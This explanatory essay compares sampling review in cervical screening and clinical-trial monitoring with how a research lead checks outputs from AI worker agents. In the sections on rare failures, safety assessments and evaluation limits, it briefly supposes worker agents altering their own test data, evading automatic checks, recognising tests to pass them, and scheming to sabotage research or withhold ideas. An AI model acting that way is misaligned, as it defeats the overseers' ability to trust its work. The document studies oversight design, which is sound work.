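US rules (eCFR) require laboratories to review at least 10% of the cervical screening cases that their screeners call negative. The sample must include both randomly selected cases and patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer, and the laboratory must finish the review before it reports the results. If a patient turns out to have a serious abnormality, the laboratory must also re-examine that patient's negative slides from the previous five years.

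By 1999, all laboratories in Wales and 96% of those in England were looking briefly at every negative slide, according to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme. The recommended time was 60 seconds a slide. At least two laboratories mixed in known positive slides to test whether the quick check worked.

Schenck (2000), in *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing*, combined 14 studies of the quick check and compared them with older data on full rescreening of a random sample. These are the approximate results for 100,000 slides first reported as negative:

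| Found by the second check | Quick check of all 100,000 | Full rescreening of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Slides with any abnormality | 180 | 38 |
| Slides with precancerous changes | 70 | 12–13 |
| Slides with severe precancerous changes | 20 | 2–3 |

Full rescreening was more accurate on any one slide. If laboratories had fully rescreened all 100,000 slides and found abnormalities at the same rate as in the sample, they would have found about 380 abnormal slides. The quick check found a little under half that number, but nearly 80% of the severe cases, perhaps because these are easier to see.

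The quick check also finds about twice as many abnormal slides per hour as full rescreening, and more than three times as many severe ones, even counting the time needed to fully examine the slides it flags. US rules allow one person to examine at most 100 slides in a working day of eight hours or more, which is nearly five minutes a slide. At that speed, full rescreening of 10,000 slides takes at least 800 hours. Checking 100,000 slides for 60 seconds each takes about 1,670 hours. Only about 9% of the slides flagged in the quick check were really abnormal, so fully examining the flagged ones would add roughly 160 hours. The comparison is not randomised, and the data on the two methods came partly from different laboratories.

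The 10% sample of negatives also helps US laboratories decide how many slides each screener may examine in a day. Laboratories must also compare each screener's results with those of the whole laboratory. A thorough random sample is better than a quick check for measuring how often someone misses an abnormality.

A research lead with 60 hours could skim all 900 approved outputs for four minutes each instead of reviewing 30 in depth. If a deep review catches a defect 60% of the time, the 30 reviews find 0.7 defects on average. The skims would match that if they caught 2% of the defects, but the lead also has to follow up false alarms. Suppose the lead suspects 2.8% of sound outputs, the rate in the smear studies, and 10% of defective ones. The lead could then skim about 470 outputs, review every suspected output in depth, and find about 1.1 defects.

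A skim might not catch even 10%. The person checking a smear looks at the cells themselves, whereas a lead who skims a write-up sees only the worker agent's description of the evidence. Skimming the write-up of the mathematics experiment for four minutes would have revealed nothing, but a lead who spent that time reading the original model's wrong answers might have noticed that some of them stopped in the middle of a calculation.

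### Monitoring clinical trials

People who run clinical trials send monitors to hospitals to check that staff follow the trial's rules. Many trials used to require full source data verification, in which the monitor compares every recorded value with the patient's medical records. This is expensive, and regulators now encourage checks matched to a trial's risks.

*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) reports the ADAMON study, which randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to extensive monitoring or cheaper, risk-adapted monitoring. At the extensive sites, monitors verified all the data for every patient. At the risk-adapted sites, they confirmed that every patient existed and had consented, but checked other key data for only a sample. In trials of intermediate risk, the sample was at least 20% of patients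 at sites without noticeable problems and at least 50% at sites with them. The study excluded high-risk trials, for which the two approaches are almost the same.

Independent auditors who did not know how each site had been monitored then examined the files of 1,618 patients. They found at least one major violation for 64% of patients at extensively monitored sites and 59% at the others. Monitors had spent 2.7 times as long at the extensively monitored sites, but Brosteanu and colleagues found almost no difference in violations after adjusting for variation between trials and sites. They calculate that extensive monitoring could have reduced the share of patients with a violation by at most about eight percentage points.

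This supports sampling, but it also reflects poorly on both kinds of monitoring. Brosteanu and colleagues had expected violations in 5% to 10% of patients. Violations did not consistently fall among patients who joined a site later, as they would have if staff had learned from the monitors' visits. Brosteanu and colleagues blame much of the problem on complicated or badly justified trial rules, which data checking cannot fix.

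Full checking may also have a benefit that the average doesn't show. Of the serious medical events that hospital staff failed to report on time, 18% went entirely unreported at extensively monitored sites, compared with 31% at risk-adapted ones. All the sites also knew that an audit was coming, which may have made them more careful and reduced the difference between the groups. A French study, OPTIMON, compared conventional with risk-based monitoring in research of low to intermediate risk, but its results were not yet available when ADAMON was published.

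#### Visits prompted by warning signs

A third study, TEMPER, tested whether warning signs identify the hospitals most in need of a visit. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*. They used three large cancer trials that already chose which hospitals to visit based on such signs, or triggers. These included late forms, many missing values and unusually high or low rates of serious medical events. The researchers matched 42 hospitals that had set off triggers with 42 similar hospitals that had set off few or none, and sent monitors to both groups.

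| Visits that found at least one new problem of this kind | Triggered sites | Untriggered sites | Difference, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any major or critical problem | 88% | 81% | 7 points (−8 to 23) |
| The same, leaving out repeat consent | 86% | 60% | 26 points (8 to 44) |
| The same, leaving out all consent problems | 69% | 45% | 24 points (3 to 44) |
| Any critical problem | 36% | 19% | 17 points (−2 to 35) |

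On the main measure, the triggers hardly distinguished the two groups. Problems with repeat consent, where staff must ask patients to sign again after a minor change to the information about side effects, were so common that most sites had at least one. The difference was clearer when these problems were left out. A committee that did not know which sites were triggered had recommended that analysis before anyone saw the results, so it deserves some weight. However, the triggered sites were slightly larger, and monitors checked more consent forms there, which gave them more chances to find problems.

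*Implementing monitoring triggers and matching of triggered and control sites* acknowledges that the triggers came from existing practice rather than evidence. Many research leads would choose their warning signs the same way. If the trial teams had visited only triggered sites and found problems at 88% of them, they would have thought the triggers worked very well. They needed the untriggered visits to learn that 81% of the other sites had problems too.

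Central statistical monitoring, in which software looks for odd patterns in the data from every trial site, has stronger support. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning trials, reports that the method has improved several measures of data quality. This monitoring is medicine's closest equivalent to running automatic checks on every research output.

### Rare, severe failures

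None of these results shows that sampling can protect against a failure that is very rare and very harmful. By the rule of three, a lead would have to review about 30,000 random outputs without finding such a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 contain one. At two hours each, that is 60,000 hours, or about 19 years at 60 hours a week, and the team would probably replace its models many times in that period. If the lead recognises the failure only 60% of the time, the number of reviews needed rises to 50,000.

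Deming's rule can still require checking everything. A failure that wastes 20,000 hours and occurs once in 10,000 outputs wastes an average of two hours per output, which is as long as a review takes. If the failure wastes more than that, reviewing every output is worthwhile in principle. In practice, the lead needs a quicker check that looks only for that failure, such as an automatic search for outputs in which a worker agent changed its own test data. Preventing the failure is better still, because no search is needed if worker agents aren't permitted to change the test data.

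A team can gather evidence about an automatic check much faster than about the failures it is meant to catch. Suppose the lead reviews 300 random outputs before the check runs and finds no severe failures, which puts the rate at which worker agents produce them below about 1%. The team then plants 300 severe failures and the check catches them all, so its miss rate is also below about 1%. If both limits hold, fewer than 1 in 10,000 outputs contain a severe failure that the check misses. Each limit has 95% confidence, so the combined claim has at least 90%. The reviews take 600 hours, instead of the 60,000 needed to establish the same limit by sampling alone.

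This shortcut depends heavily on the planted failures being as hard to catch as real ones. If real failures came from an agent trying to evade the check, the check could miss nearly all of them, and the team could claim only the original limit of about 1%. The lead also has to be able to recognise a severe failure in the 300 random reviews.

### Results that support a safety assessment

In research on whether AI systems are safe, one ordinary mistake can have severe consequences. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps study the next. The final product is an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is wrong and the company deploys the model, the flawed model helps assess its successor.

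Most sciences can recover from mistakes. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the ether, and the field gave up the idea after the Michelson-Morley experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on correcting mistakes later, because researchers might discover that an assessment was too optimistic only after a dangerous model was in use.

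Suppose an assessment depends on 20 of the approved outputs in the example week, and a defect in any one of them would overturn it. If each has a 4% chance of being defective and the defects are independent, the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.96^20, or 44%. A random sample of 30 from the 900 would include fewer than one of the 20 on average, but the lead can review all 20 in 40 hours. If the lead catches 60% of defects and the team corrects them, the chance that all 20 are sound rises to 72%. A second reviewer with the same catch rate and independent misses would raise it to 88%.

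The lead should check every result that an important decision depends on and sample the rest. This requires a list of the results behind each major conclusion, and someone has to confirm that the list is complete. For the mathematics experiment, the list would have to include the shared evaluation script as well as the experiment itself.

Even 20 sound results can lead to a wrong assessment if the team combines them badly. For example, suppose a company runs three safety tests, and each has a 10% chance of passing a scheming model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that such a model passes all three is 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the model can recognise tests, in which case it passes all three. Each test can still have a 10% chance of passing the model overall, but the chance that all three do so is about 5%, which is 50 times as high.

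A lead who reviewed each test separately would find no defect, because the error is in treating the three results as independent. The lead also has to review the argument that connects them. Bowkis and colleagues consider this one of the hardest parts of the work, because researchers rarely know how strongly the uncertainties in different results are related.

### Work that reviewers cannot judge

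More review helps only if the reviewer can recognise a bad result. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear standards of success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Anyone can see whether a photograph shows a bus, though it is hard to write down exactly how. People's judgement may be consistently wrong on other fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a laboratory test implies about a model's behaviour in the real world.

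If a lead catches only 5% of the defects in such work, a clean sample is very little evidence that the work is sound. Thirty clean reviews would normally limit the defect rate to 9.5%, but dividing that by a 5% catch rate gives 190%, so the sample sets no upper limit. After 300 clean reviews, the defect rate could still be about 20%. Full review may be worthwhile when the stakes are high enough, as the table of thresholds shows, but the team can't treat an output as sound just because it passed review.

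Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that people should therefore begin by delegating the safety research they can evaluate well. Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds:

- In "number-go-up" research, the main question is whether a clear measurement improved.
- In normal science, researchers can test a hypothesis by experiment or check a proof.
- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they have to rely mainly on thinking about the problem.

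People have a good record of evaluating normal science, and much safety research is normal science. Carlsmith is therefore optimistic about automating research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. The agents could then do a lot of work on evaluation itself, such as testing ways for AI to help people judge difficult research, or studying how an agent's behaviour on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't. With better evaluation methods, people could delegate conceptual research more safely too.

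Carlsmith acknowledges that the plan has limits. AI help may not be enough to let an untrained person judge new research in string theory, for instance. Scheming agents could sabotage research or hold back their best ideas, so people would need stricter standards for evaluating their work. There may also be too little time to finish the research before more dangerous systems arrive.

Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful that the checkable work can be separated from the rest. Writing code for an experiment is a crisp task, but an agent that tests a model for dangerous behaviour also has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret the responses. Because researchers can't safely put a model in a position to do serious harm, they have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results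 apply to the real danger. Formal proof has a similar limit, because a proof can be correct even if the statement it proves has little to do with safety.

The best method from Anthropic's nine research agents performed much worse on unfamiliar coding problems than on the agents' own task. Anthropic could measure that shortfall because the coding problems had known answers. A lead who wants to know whether a safety method will work on a future, more capable model has no known answers to check against.

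The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether success on checkable work can provide good evidence about the rest. Carlsmith thinks studying agents' behaviour could be extremely informative, provided the agents are not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can directly confirm a prediction about performance on tasks that people judge badly. A lead can partly test such a prediction by giving agents old research questions that were once hard to judge but that later experiments settled, as long as the agents have not already learned the answers. Good results would support delegating similar questions, though questions that remain unsettled may be harder in ways the old ones were not.
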